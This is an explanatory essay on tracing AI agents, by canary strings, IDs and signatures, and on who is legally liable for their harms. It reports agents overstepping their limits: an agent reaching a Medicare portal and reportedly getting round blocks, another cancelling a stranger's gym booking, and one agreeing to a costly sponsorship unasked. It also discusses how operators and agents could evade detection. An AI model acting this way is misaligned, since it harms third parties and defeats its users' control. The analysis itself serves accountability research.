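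The researchers ran tests in three settings. For conversations, they generated 200,000 synthetic twelve-turn chats covering 41 scenarios. For web browsing, they used pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For cyberattacks, they built an agent that attempted 15 web-hacking exercises. Exact strings worked almost perfectly whenever they reached the model. The table gives the results for semantic canaries in tests where five properties were planted each time and the operator did not try to evade the search.

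| Setting | Marked items found | Unmarked items wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Cyberattack sessions | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Hosts can reduce false matches by requiring more of the planted properties to be present, but they will also miss more of the agents they are looking for. For web pages, requiring all five properties instead of four lowered the false-match rate to 2.0% and the detection rate to 86.3%.

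Even a low false-match rate can implicate many innocent customers. If 100,000 comparable conversations were active in the window, a rate of 1.5% would produce about 1,500 false matches alongside the one correct session. In the strictest conversation setting that Chocron and colleagues highlight, the rate was 0.2%. That would still produce about 200 false matches, and the host would find the right session only 79% of the time. A second exchange with the agent would help narrow the matches. If errors in the two searches were independent, fewer than one innocent session on average would match both times, but the chance of finding the right session both times would fall to about 62%. Exact strings largely avoid false matches because a random code is very unlikely to appear in another session by chance.

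The computation a search requires depends much more on how many sessions are active in the window than on the size of the host's whole archive. In a benchmark of exact-string search on 2,000 to 13,000 documents, search time rose in proportion to the number of documents. That is encouraging for larger searches, though a major host would have far more sessions to check, and semantic canaries require a classifier to examine each one. Chocron and colleagues argue that hosts already run similar classifiers to enforce their safety rules. They did not test the protocol on any host's production service.

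Operators who expect such a search can try to disguise what the agent reads before it reaches the host. Exact-string canaries offer little protection against this. Semantic canaries were robust on web pages but much less so in conversations, where the most damaging form of rewriting tested cut detection from 96% to 19% with five canaries. Planting more of them recovered some of the loss. Attempts at evasion also tended to make the agents worse at their tasks, which gives malicious operators some reason not to try. The tests do not establish how much performance an operator would have to give up to avoid detection.

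Some of the detection rates may also be too high. The marked web pages and cyberattack sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text, and the researchers ran no tests that controlled for length. The false-match rate for cyberattacks comes from only 150 sessions. The protocol assumes the host is honest, keeps adequate logs and does not warn the operator.

The protocol might well have identified MJ Rathbun's operator. The agent read comments on GitHub, and nothing in the operator's account of events suggests they filtered its inputs. GitHub's abuse team could have posted a comment containing a unique string and asked the main model hosts to search for it. Using several providers would have given the operator limited protection, because a match at any one host would have led to the operator's customer account. But Shambaugh could not have run the search himself,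 and the hosts would have had to agree to take part.

### Identifiers, signatures and customer checks

The protocol does not require honest operators to register or disclose who they are. Several other proposals would have agents carry identification before anything goes wrong. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues designed a system in which each instance has a unique identifier and attributes such as safety documents, a record of past incidents, or links to the instances that created it.

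Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who sets up an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates sub-agents, possibly with different companies, and each one calls through a telephone company that records its ID. When victims complain, the police can follow the IDs to the companies running the sub-agents, and then to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues suggest that IDs might only save time, since the police could perhaps have traced the sub-agents' internet addresses anyway.

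An ID is useful evidence only if investigators can trust that its claimed author wrote it, that nobody altered it in transit, and that it belongs to the instance that presented it. Digital signatures can help establish all three. The sender signs a message with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether it has changed. But a valid signature does not guarantee that the signed information is true. Chan and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on flawed IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise to challenge them.

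Signing each request also makes tracing easier, even if the signature does not name the user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, that cryptographically signed the requests it sent to websites. If a website receives a harmful request with this signature, its operator can tell that ChatGPT Agent sent it and go straight to OpenAI instead of asking every host. OpenAI would still have to use its records to connect the request to a customer.

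*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends collecting more evidence. A service would check the operator's signature and that the user had permitted this particular action, then issue a receipt. This record could help settle whether an agent exceeded its instructions, which a signature alone cannot do. However, Loosemore notes that some agents act inside a customer's ordinary browser or app, where the service may not be able to tell them from the customer.

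Customer identity checks cover the final step, linking an account to a legal person. A host might ask for a passport or company documents before it opens an account. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring a government-issued ID from organisations that wanted to use some of its most advanced models through its programming interface. These checks help only after investigators have found the account that caused the harm. Even then, they can lead only to a front person or a shell company.

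These methods pose different privacy risks. The search protocol doesn't identify ordinary users to the services they visit, but a host has to keep and search the contents of many innocent people's sessions. Identity checks create a store of documents that hackers could steal or governments could demand. Persistent identifiers could let services follow one person across the web. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No airline needs to know all of that, but detailed records of the agent's instructions could reveal it.

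Chan and colleagues suggest restricting access to sensitive attributes. For example, a service might see a random identifier, and only the authorities could learn the user's name. They recommend limited experiments with IDs in high-stakes areas, such as large payments and contact with people, and would let agents without IDs keep some access to services. This seems a reasonable compromise, since most of what agents do is harmless.

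### What companies and governments have adopted

Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and only 7 published stable names and internet addresses that websites could use to verify them. Because a published name is easy to copy, *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents sign their identity declarations, with a registry of operators' public keys for checking the signatures.

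Agents that identify themselves honestly can also be at a disadvantage. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) tested popular websites and a sample of less popular ones, and found that about one in five refused an agent that identified itself as AI. Most of these refusals disappeared when the agent claimed to be an ordinary browser. Operators will have little reason to adopt identifiers voluntarily if websites treat identified agents worse than disguised ones. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that services could instead require IDs, but notes that this is harder for services that also deal with people and other software.

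Technical standards for identifying agents are still being developed. Flanagan reported in December 2026 that participants at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, discussed whether existing identifiers refer to a piece of software or to a particular instance of it. The distinction matters for attribution because thousands of customers may run the same software. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a system that ties an agent's name to a web domain and records it in a public log. The system's specifications are still drafts. Proof that an agent belongs to a domain also does not necessarily reveal who owns the domain.

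In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposed a demonstration project for agents inside organisations. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and the project was still being planned in November, according to the notice for a conference talk by one of the paper's authors (Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* indicates that the project does not aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones victims most need to trace. In August, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that government agencies had no unified way to establish the identity of their own AI agents, as reported in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence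 Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

China's market regulator went further in June 2026 by publishing national standards that include identity codes and a unified identity system for all AI agents, as Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*. A Sina news item, *给“AI”发身份证，国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), describes the seven standards as "guiding", which suggests that companies do not have to follow them, and malicious operators presumably won't.

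### Where tracing stops

If operators run the model themselves, no hosting company has a log to search. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case, and argue that most operators prefer hosted models because they are more capable and easier to use. But better tracing would give malicious operators a reason to leave hosted services. Investigators would then have to rely on internet addresses, payments and the accounts the agent used elsewhere. If the operator rented the computer, the cloud company would have a customer record, but there may be no such record if the operator owned it. The services that agents interact with could require every agent to have an ID, though Chan and colleagues point out that people who run their own models for legitimate reasons would then need an easy way to get one.

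**Stolen accounts and hijacked agents.** A correct trace can lead to someone who did nothing wrong. Criminals can steal an account or an agent's ID, and the logs will then point to the real owner. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page that make someone else's agent leak data, and the session will then be traced to the agent's operator. To penalize the right party, investigators have to establish who controlled the account and how the agent got its instructions. For this reason, Chan and colleagues advise against treating IDs as conclusive evidence.

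The search protocol works only while the host keeps a record of what the model read. The logs will probably be gone before anyone discovers harm that emerges slowly, such as from bad pension advice. Keeping them longer would help investigators, but it would cost money and expose more private conversations in a breach. Chan and colleagues note that financial institutions already have to keep records for set periods, and lawmakers could impose similar rules on agents that give financial advice.

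Naming a foreign or state-backed operator does little to deter it if no court can reach it. Chocron and colleagues describe an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets in which a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Because the model was hosted, the group's activity passed through the host's systems. A host can close such accounts and stop that use of its model, but victims are unlikely to collect damages from a foreign intelligence service.

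**Chains of agents with several owners.** Delegation is even harder to trace when the agents belong to different companies. Srinivasan, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s website, notes that the company whose agent started the task may not know which other agents took part, because its agent chose them during the task. Most systems do not record what agents pass to each other. A canary would lead investigators to the account behind whichever agent read it. They could find the other accounts only if the agents had passed the canary along or if records connected each agent to the one that instructed it.

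Srinivasan proposes mandatory logs of every handoff, covering which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Standard formats for such logs already exist, so the main thing missing is a legal duty to keep them. To deter harm, the logs should also identify the operator, since the operator often chooses the agent's permissions and supervision. Access to the instructions would also have to be restricted, given the privacy risks Flanagan describes.

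### Cybercrime as a benchmark for q

Arrest rates for ordinary cybercrime give a rough idea of how low q could be for operators who hide. In *To Catch a Hacker* (2018), the US think tank Third Way estimated that about 0.3% of cybercrime incidents reported to the FBI led to an arrest. Counting unreported incidents, it suggested that the true rate might be closer to 0.05%. If q were 0.3%, a company whose agent did $2 million of harm would expect to pay $6,000, and courts would have to multiply damages by more than 300 to compensate.

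That estimate is a poor guide to AI agents in general. It is eight years old, counts arrests rather than payments to victims, and concerns people who mostly intended to commit crimes and avoid capture. At the other extreme, when a phone network's agent harasses customers in the network's own name, the customers know whom to blame, so q depends mainly on whether they notice the wider pattern and can win in court.

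Better tracing would probably most affect operators between these extremes, who do not intend harm but are hard to identify from outside. Chocron and colleagues describe a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of requests an hour to another company's service. Its operator has no reason to disguise what the agent reads, so searching for a unique string from one of the service's replies could be enough to find the account. A professional fraudster could respond to the same search by switching to a self-run model.

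## Who the law makes pay

A successful trace gives the victim or the police a party to pursue. Whether that party has to pay depends on what the law requires a court to find, and judges and legislators developed most of these requirements for harm that people do themselves. Some rules allow liability even when nobody intended the act, but under others the lack of intent usually defeats the case.

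| Legal route | What a court must find | If nobody intended the agent's act |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant took too little care, and this caused foreseeable harm | Intent is unnecessary, but the harm may be hard to foresee |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | Intent is unnecessary, but the victim has to prove a defect |
| Vicarious liability | An employee committed a wrong in the course of the job | Software cannot commit a legal wrong, so courts would have to extend the rule |
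| Criminal law | A prohibited act and, for most serious offences, a guilty state of mind | There is usually no offence |

### Negligence

A customer who sues the phone network for negligence has to show that the network owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of harm it could have foreseen. They do not have to show that anyone at the network wanted the harassment.

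Agents make foreseeability harder to judge. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) points out that a developer cannot predict which error a model will make in a new situation, and a user cannot predict the steps an agent will take to carry out a vague instruction. If courts asked whether anyone could have foreseen the exact sequence of events, careless companies would often escape liability. Yao credits Lior with one reply, that courts can ask a more general question because alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even when a particular one is not. Yao accepts this but notes that it does not settle how to divide fault among several parties.

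A victim may also win without a causal explanation. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that runs a red light. A court can infer fault from the circumstances without examining the vehicle's data.

Plaintiffs often find it harder to show that the company took too little care. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that they would have to find fault with a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards while norms for these are still emerging. But he expects negligence law to push companies towards stronger controls, as it has in computer security.

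Where courts do know what reasonable care is, negligence creates a strong incentive to take it. But a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the harm that remains, so it may run too many agents. Suppose courts expect the phone network to have a person approve its agent's risky actions. In the earlier example, approval costs $30,000 a year and leaves $10,000 of expected harm. If the agent is worth $35,000 a year, the network will run it because customers bear that harm, even though society loses $5,000 a year overall.

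Negligence law also gives companies little reason to look for new precautions. A company does not pay for harm if it knew of no precaution that would have reduced the risk. If it discovers one, courts may start to expect the company to use it, so the discovery can even increase the company's costs.

### Paying without fault

Strict liability corrects both problems in principle, because the company pays for the harm even if it was careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law applies strict liability to such "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can create large risks even when people are careful.

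Calo thinks US courts are unlikely to extend this treatment to AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. The doctrine also requires that the activity be uncommon. It could therefore cover a developer's riskiest experiments, such as testing how well an unreleased model can hack, while leaving most commercial agents, such as those used in customer service, under negligence.

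Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argues that AI norms are too new for tort law to be a reliable guide, and that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. Weil (2025) disputes this in *The Case for AI Liability*. That AI norms are new seems a better argument against negligence than against strict liability, since a court applying strict liability does not have to decide what reasonable care would have been. The worry about smaller developers is more serious, because they would have to pay for accidents they had no known way to prevent, and many could not afford a large claim.

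Strict liability does not fully solve the problem of finding new precautions either. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that liability alone is a poor tool for public-good problems, in which people benefit from things they did not pay for. Safety research is a plausible example if rivals can copy the results, because the developer that funds it would not gain from the reduction in its rivals' damages.

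Product liability requires the victim to prove a defect, so it is less strict than many people assume. For a design defect, many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless. If a messaging tool lets an agent send unlimited texts, an obvious alternative is to cap the number. But when an agent pursues an unwanted goal that no known training method would have removed, the victim may have no alternative design to offer.

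### Treating the agent like an employee

An employer pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Applying this rule to AI agents would give operators most of the incentives of strict liability. The victim would only have to show that the agent did something for which a human employee would be liable, and would not have to reconstruct how the operator configured it.

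Courts cannot apply the rule as it stands, because software is not a legal person and cannot owe a duty of care. They would also have to decide when an agent was still doing its assigned task. Employers are generally liable for harm an employee causes during a minor deviation from the job (a "detour"), but not after the employee abandons the job for private purposes (a "frolic").

Yao proposes adapting these distinctions to AI agents. If an agent replaces the user's goal with one of its own, Yao treats this as a frolic, so the user owes nothing and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. If the agent pursues the user's goal by means the user never approved, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose methods the client is generally not liable for. Responsibility then tends to fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent dangerous tools without adequate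 limits.

Yao's example of the second situation is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed without his approval to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Under Yao's approach, much would depend on whether the agent's software gave him a real chance to stop the payment.

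The contractor comparison could encourage users to be less careful. A user who gives careful instructions controls the agent's methods and looks more like an employer, while one who types a single sentence and leaves the agent unsupervised looks more like a client and could owe less. Carelessness should not reduce what a user owes. Yao partly meets this objection by reducing protection for users who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority.

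Yao would also require developers to build in a confirmation step before high-risk actions, checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and tamper-evident logs. If a company that controlled the logs could not produce them, a court could presume the missing logs would have supported the victim's case. That would weaken the incentive to delete evidence, which was one of the main problems with relying on larger damages.

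### Crimes that require intent

Computer intrusion shows the difficulty in criminal law most clearly. Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to intentionally cause access to restricted data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires intent and knowledge, and the main offences under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require intentional access to a computer.

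In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during research by the company. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie says this makes prosecution difficult because the agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had the intent or knowledge, even though the agent may have acted in ways nobody directed or foresaw.

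*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) finds the same gap in crimes that agents commit with human help. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to run it. The user and the developer have no criminal intent, and the hired workers may not know what they are part of, so a crime appears to have occurred with no one guilty of it.

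The gap does not protect people who deliberately use agents to commit crimes. Criminal law has long treated someone who acts through an unwitting person as the perpetrator. Krook cites an old English case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She passed it to their child, who died, and the court convicted the husband of murder. A fraudster who instructs an agent to run a scam is at least as clearly responsible.

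It is harder to decide whether the user is liable when the agent goes beyond a criminal instruction. Krook suggests that the user is liable for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as a possible outcome. But since the UK Supreme Court's decision in *R v Jogee* (2016), English law has treated an accomplice's foresight only as evidence of intention, not as a substitute for it. The gap in liability is therefore somewhat wider than Krook suggests.

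Requiring knowledge also gives companies a reason not to monitor their agents. A laboratory that watches its agent enter another company's network and lets it continue has a much weaker defence than one that reads the logs a month later. Courts can sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but not ordinary inattention.

The Medicare case may fail for a simpler reason, which is that the data may have been open to anyone. Australia's offence applies to data behind an access control system. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that archived code suggests the portal itself directed visitors to an address that required no login. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had found a way around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. Neither the government nor OpenAI had released the agent's logs when the report appeared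 in September, so outsiders could not tell which account was right. If the data was open, even a person who did the same thing deliberately might not have committed this offence.

### Closing the criminal gap

Legislators could require recklessness instead of intent. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. This would cover a developer that had seen its agents break into outside systems and kept running the same tests without new safeguards. It would cover the first such incident only if the developer had some idea it could happen.

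Krook would go further and create offences that require no intent. Users and hired workers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers for public harm and systemic risks. Krook also proposes corporate-governance liability for developers and separate offences for users who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards.

The usual objection to strict criminal liability is that it punishes people who did nothing blameworthy. Krook's "common knowledge" condition partly answers this objection for users, but it would be hard to apply because specialists have known for years that agents exploit loopholes, while someone installing their first agent may not know this. The objection is weaker for a large developer facing a fine, though even a fine loses some of its stigma if careful companies are fined too.

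Australia already has a broader rule for companies. A court can attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. But an employee, agent or officer must still have committed the physical act while acting within "his or her" authority, and a court may well decide that this wording excludes software.

A corporate offence written for AI agents could avoid the problem. Section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010 makes a company guilty if someone associated with it pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Legislators could not copy this directly for AI, because section 7 requires a human to have committed the underlying bribery offence. They could instead base the offence on the agent's conduct, so that a company would be guilty if its agent entered a computer system without permission, unless the company could prove it had reasonable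 procedures to prevent this.

Such an offence would give companies much the same incentive as negligence law, but it would not require a victim who could prove losses and was willing to sue. That matters when an intrusion exposes a weakness or copies a few files but does little measurable damage. The company would also have to prove that it took care, which is sensible because it holds the evidence.

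It would share a weakness of negligence, since nobody has settled what reasonable procedures are. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales thinks the answer was easy in the Medicare case, because OpenAI could have disconnected the computer from the internet. That would have worked, but many useful agents need internet access, so a court would often have to judge subtler precautions.

Harsher criminal liability could also discourage companies from admitting what their agents did. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare access after reviewing its models' activity, and it has notified dozens of other parties about harmful activity by its models. If every admission led to a conviction, companies would have a reason to review less. A reduced penalty for prompt disclosure would help, as long as the penalty for concealment stayed much higher.

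### The law at the end of 2026

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Governor Newsom approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The effect on incentives is probably modest. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no example of a defendant using this defence successfully. Plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their case. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting evidence about causation or foreseeability, but the enacted text, California *Civil Code section 1714.46*, expressly allows such evidence. A developer therefore cannot use the agent's autonomy itself as a defence, but it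 can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The law is mainly useful for preventing courts from gradually accepting the argument that Air Canada tried.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data they do not use professionally. They have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was at fault. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

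These rules should make a consumer's claim much easier, but they would not help many victims of agent intrusions. Companies cannot claim under the directive, and it does not cover purely financial losses. A developer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not enough to reveal the defect, unless national law removes this defence. That could protect the developer of an agent whose misalignment no available test would have found.

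A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of these gaps by helping victims bring negligence-type claims, including claims against operators. Under the European Commission's September 2022 proposal, courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It did so later that year, and national law still governs these claims.

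In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. Megan Garcia had sued after her teenage son killed himself following long conversations with a companion chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its messages. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the design was defective. The order still matters to other developers because many had expected to argue that software is not a product.

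In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction in March 2026 against Perplexity's shopping agent, which used Amazon customers' accounts. The judge found that Amazon was likely to prove that the agent had its users' permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity appealed. The agent was doing what Perplexity had built it to do, so intent was easier to show than it would be after an accidental intrusion.

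**Regulators.** The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices without proving that a company intended harm. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation, but it can obtain an order that controls the company's conduct for years and seek penalties if the company breaks it. The immediate risk to a developer is therefore losing some control over its products, which may matter more to it than a fine.

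Prosecutors had announced no charge over the 2026 Medicare intrusion by 29 September, when Information Age reported that a government taskforce was considering law enforcement and new legislation. Axios describes a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI over deaths, mental distress and public nuisance, but none concerns an intrusion by an agent. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident that year, which is a much smaller step than a lawsuit or a settlement.

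Lawyers are generally more certain that businesses deploying agents will be liable than that developers will be. The law firm Mallesons advises that Australian organisations will in many cases be liable for what their agents do, under consumer, contract, privacy or negligence law. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that important gaps remain in the law, especially for model developers.

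### An agent takes someone's place in a gym queue

An Australian case shows that many parties can contribute to one small harm. A man named Andrew asked his agent to book him into a popular gym class. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the open-source program behind MJ Rathbun, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent found it could book classes further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew, who was fourth on a waiting list, then asked whether it could move him to the top.

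The agent replied that it had already tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the front. Andrew told it to undo the change, but it could not. The booking system checked a user's authority before making a reservation or adding them to a waiting list, but not before cancelling one. Nobody appears to have told the person who lost their place.

**The user.** The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had invited the result by asking to jump a queue when no legitimate feature allowed it. But the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that the first cancellation came before that request. Andrew could have required the agent to ask before each action. The Australian Signals Directorate's response to the case (ASD, 2026) recommends such human review and tells individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Andrew might reasonably have thought booking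 a gym class met that description. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* raises the wider concern that users with little technical expertise would have to pay for errors they could not have foreseen.

**The developers.** Anthropic could train its model not to interfere with other people's bookings, and OpenClaw's developers could require confirmation before such changes. Either measure could protect strangers from many users' agents. But Anthropic didn't make OpenClaw or choose the permissions Andrew gave it, and volunteers who contribute to an open-source program may be unable to pay damages.

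**The booking company** could have prevented the cancellation by adding a check it already used elsewhere in the same system. ASD advises organisations that develop online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly.

Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, lists all of these parties as possible defendants. According to The Next Web, the outcome would depend on how much Andrew had authorised, how foreseeable the risks were, and whether anyone was acting in trade or commerce. There will probably be no lawsuit, because even an hour of a lawyer's time would cost more than a place in a gym queue is worth.

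### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident costs should fall on the party that can avoid them most cheaply. In the gym case, that seems to be the booking company, because an engineer might be able to add the missing authorisation check in an afternoon, while training a model to behave well requires a research project.

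The answer may change when many websites are involved. Suppose 5,000 online services have similar flaws, and each would spend $1,000 finding and fixing its own, for a total of $5 million. If a developer could prevent its agents from exploiting all of them for $2 million, that would be cheaper overall, even though each service could fix its own flaw for far less. These figures are invented, and the comparison could easily go the other way. Fixing the flaws would also protect the services from human hackers and other companies' agents, which the developer's measure would not.

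A court hearing one case will tend to notice the missing check and overlook the other 4,999 services. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later suggested a test that is easier for courts to apply. Under this test, liability should fall on whoever is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. For an agent's general tendency to exploit loopholes, this is usually the developer, which sees failures across many customers and can change the model. For a retention agent with too much freedom to message customers, it is more likely the phone network.

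The principle works less well when several parties should each take a precaution. If the developer pays all the damages, the booking company has no reason to fix its software. But dividing the damages can weaken everyone's incentives. Suppose the phone network is certain to be caught but pays only half the damages, with the developer paying the rest. The network's expected payment is then the same as if it were caught half the time and paid in full. In the earlier example, it would choose log review, even though human approval is better for society.

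Dividing liability by fault avoids some of this dilution. If the developer has taken reasonable care and the network has not, the network pays all the damages and has a full incentive to supervise its agent. If both have been careful, strict liability can place the remaining cost on the developer, which then has a reason to look for better precautions. Lior takes a broadly similar view that frontier laboratories are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, while companies that host or deploy models may owe a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

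This arrangement depends on whether courts can judge the network's care and whether every party can pay. Joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full sum from any responsible party, protects the victim if one of them is insolvent. If the contractor with $500,000 shared responsibility for $2 million of harm with a large developer, the developer could have to pay $1.5 million or more. The developer would therefore have a reason to refuse risky customers or require them to carry insurance. Joint and several liability could also reduce the contractor's already limited incentive to be careful, unless the developer could supervise the contractor or recover the contractor's share.

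Contracts can shift the cost after the law has assigned it. A developer that expects to pay for its customers' mistakes can charge them more, restrict what they do, or make them promise to reimburse it. Large companies can negotiate such terms and may assign the risk to whoever can best control it. Andrew could only accept the standard terms, and the stranger in the queue had no contract with him, OpenClaw or Anthropic.

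Developer liability is less effective when a model is openly released. Axios notes that it is especially hard to decide who should pay when one company's agent harms another company and the agent runs on an open model hosted by a cloud provider. The developer may be unable to monitor the agent, withdraw the model or update the copy the agent runs on. Liability could still encourage the developer to test the model before release, but after that the company running the agent, and perhaps the cloud host, can usually prevent harm more easily.

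## Whether the agent itself can be deterred

Liability affects an agent only through the person or company that pays. Some legal scholars think the law could also deter the agent more directly. They argue that an agent that weighs the advantages and disadvantages of an action before taking it could count a penalty as a disadvantage without fearing it.

### A penalty in the agent's calculation

In *'Hard AI Crime'*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) develop this idea with the example of a share-trading agent whose goal is to maximise profit. The agent may learn to make money by spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing large orders that it intends to cancel. Spoofing is a crime when a person does it. Prosecutors could charge Navinder Sarao, whose spoofing helped to trigger a crash in US stock markets in 2010, because he had chosen the strategy himself. If a trading agent works out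 the same strategy and nobody intended or foresaw it, there may be no one to convict.

Nerantzi and Sartor accept that courts cannot sensibly blame the agent, because it does not respond to moral reasons, but they think it can still respond to disincentives. Their model agent, the *machina economica*, has a utility function that assigns a value to each possible outcome. The agent estimates how likely each outcome is and picks the action with the highest expected value.

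In their worked example, market manipulation brings a gain of 10 and lawful trading brings 2. The chance of detection is 20%, and detection brings a reputational loss of 2. They then add a sanction of 100.

| Action | Value if detected (20%) | Value if undetected (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulate, no sanction | 8 | 10 | 9.6 |
| Manipulate, sanction of 100 | −92 | 10 | −10.4 |
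| Trade lawfully | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The sanction makes lawful trading the better choice, and any sanction above 38 would do the same.

Critics of the economic theory of crime have long objected that people misjudge risks, and that punishing them purely to deter others violates their rights. Nerantzi and Sartor point out that neither objection applies to a machine that is built to calculate and has no moral rights. They would set the sanction above the offender's gain, because the aim is to stop market manipulation altogether. But they would not make it infinite, because an apparently criminal act is sometimes justified, as in an emergency, and enforcers sometimes blame an innocent agent.

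One weakness of a large sanction is that it makes avoiding detection more valuable. Suppose the trading agent could cut its chance of detection from 20% to 5%. This would raise the expected value of manipulation by 15.3 with the sanction, compared with only 0.3 without it. The expected value with the sanction would then be 4.9, and manipulation would again be worth more than lawful trading. A capable agent could often lower its chance of detection, for example by spreading its orders across several accounts, but in Nerantzi and Sartor's model the agent cannot influence whether it is detected.

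The model also fits specialised trading software better than it fits an agent built on a language model. A language model does not contain a utility function that an engineer can edit. The engineer can mention a penalty in the agent's instructions or use penalties in training, but neither method guarantees that the agent will weigh the penalty correctly.

### Whose loss the agent counts

In Nerantzi and Sartor's model, the agent's utility function counts only its user's interests, so the sanction of 100 deters the agent because its user would lose 100. The threat therefore still depends on a principal who would actually pay, and it has the usual weaknesses of such threats. An agent that calculated perfectly on behalf of the contractor with $500,000 in assets would disregard any damages beyond that sum, just as the contractor would.

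An engineer could instead program the agent to count a larger penalty than its user would face. The agent would then turn down profitable violations that its user could have got away with. This would benefit everyone else, but a selfish user would have no reason to install the larger penalty and some reason to remove it. Legislators would have to require it, or make companies liable for leaving it out. The programmed penalty would then be an ex-ante control, much like a cap on messages, and the threat that led someone to install it would be an ordinary threat against a person or company.

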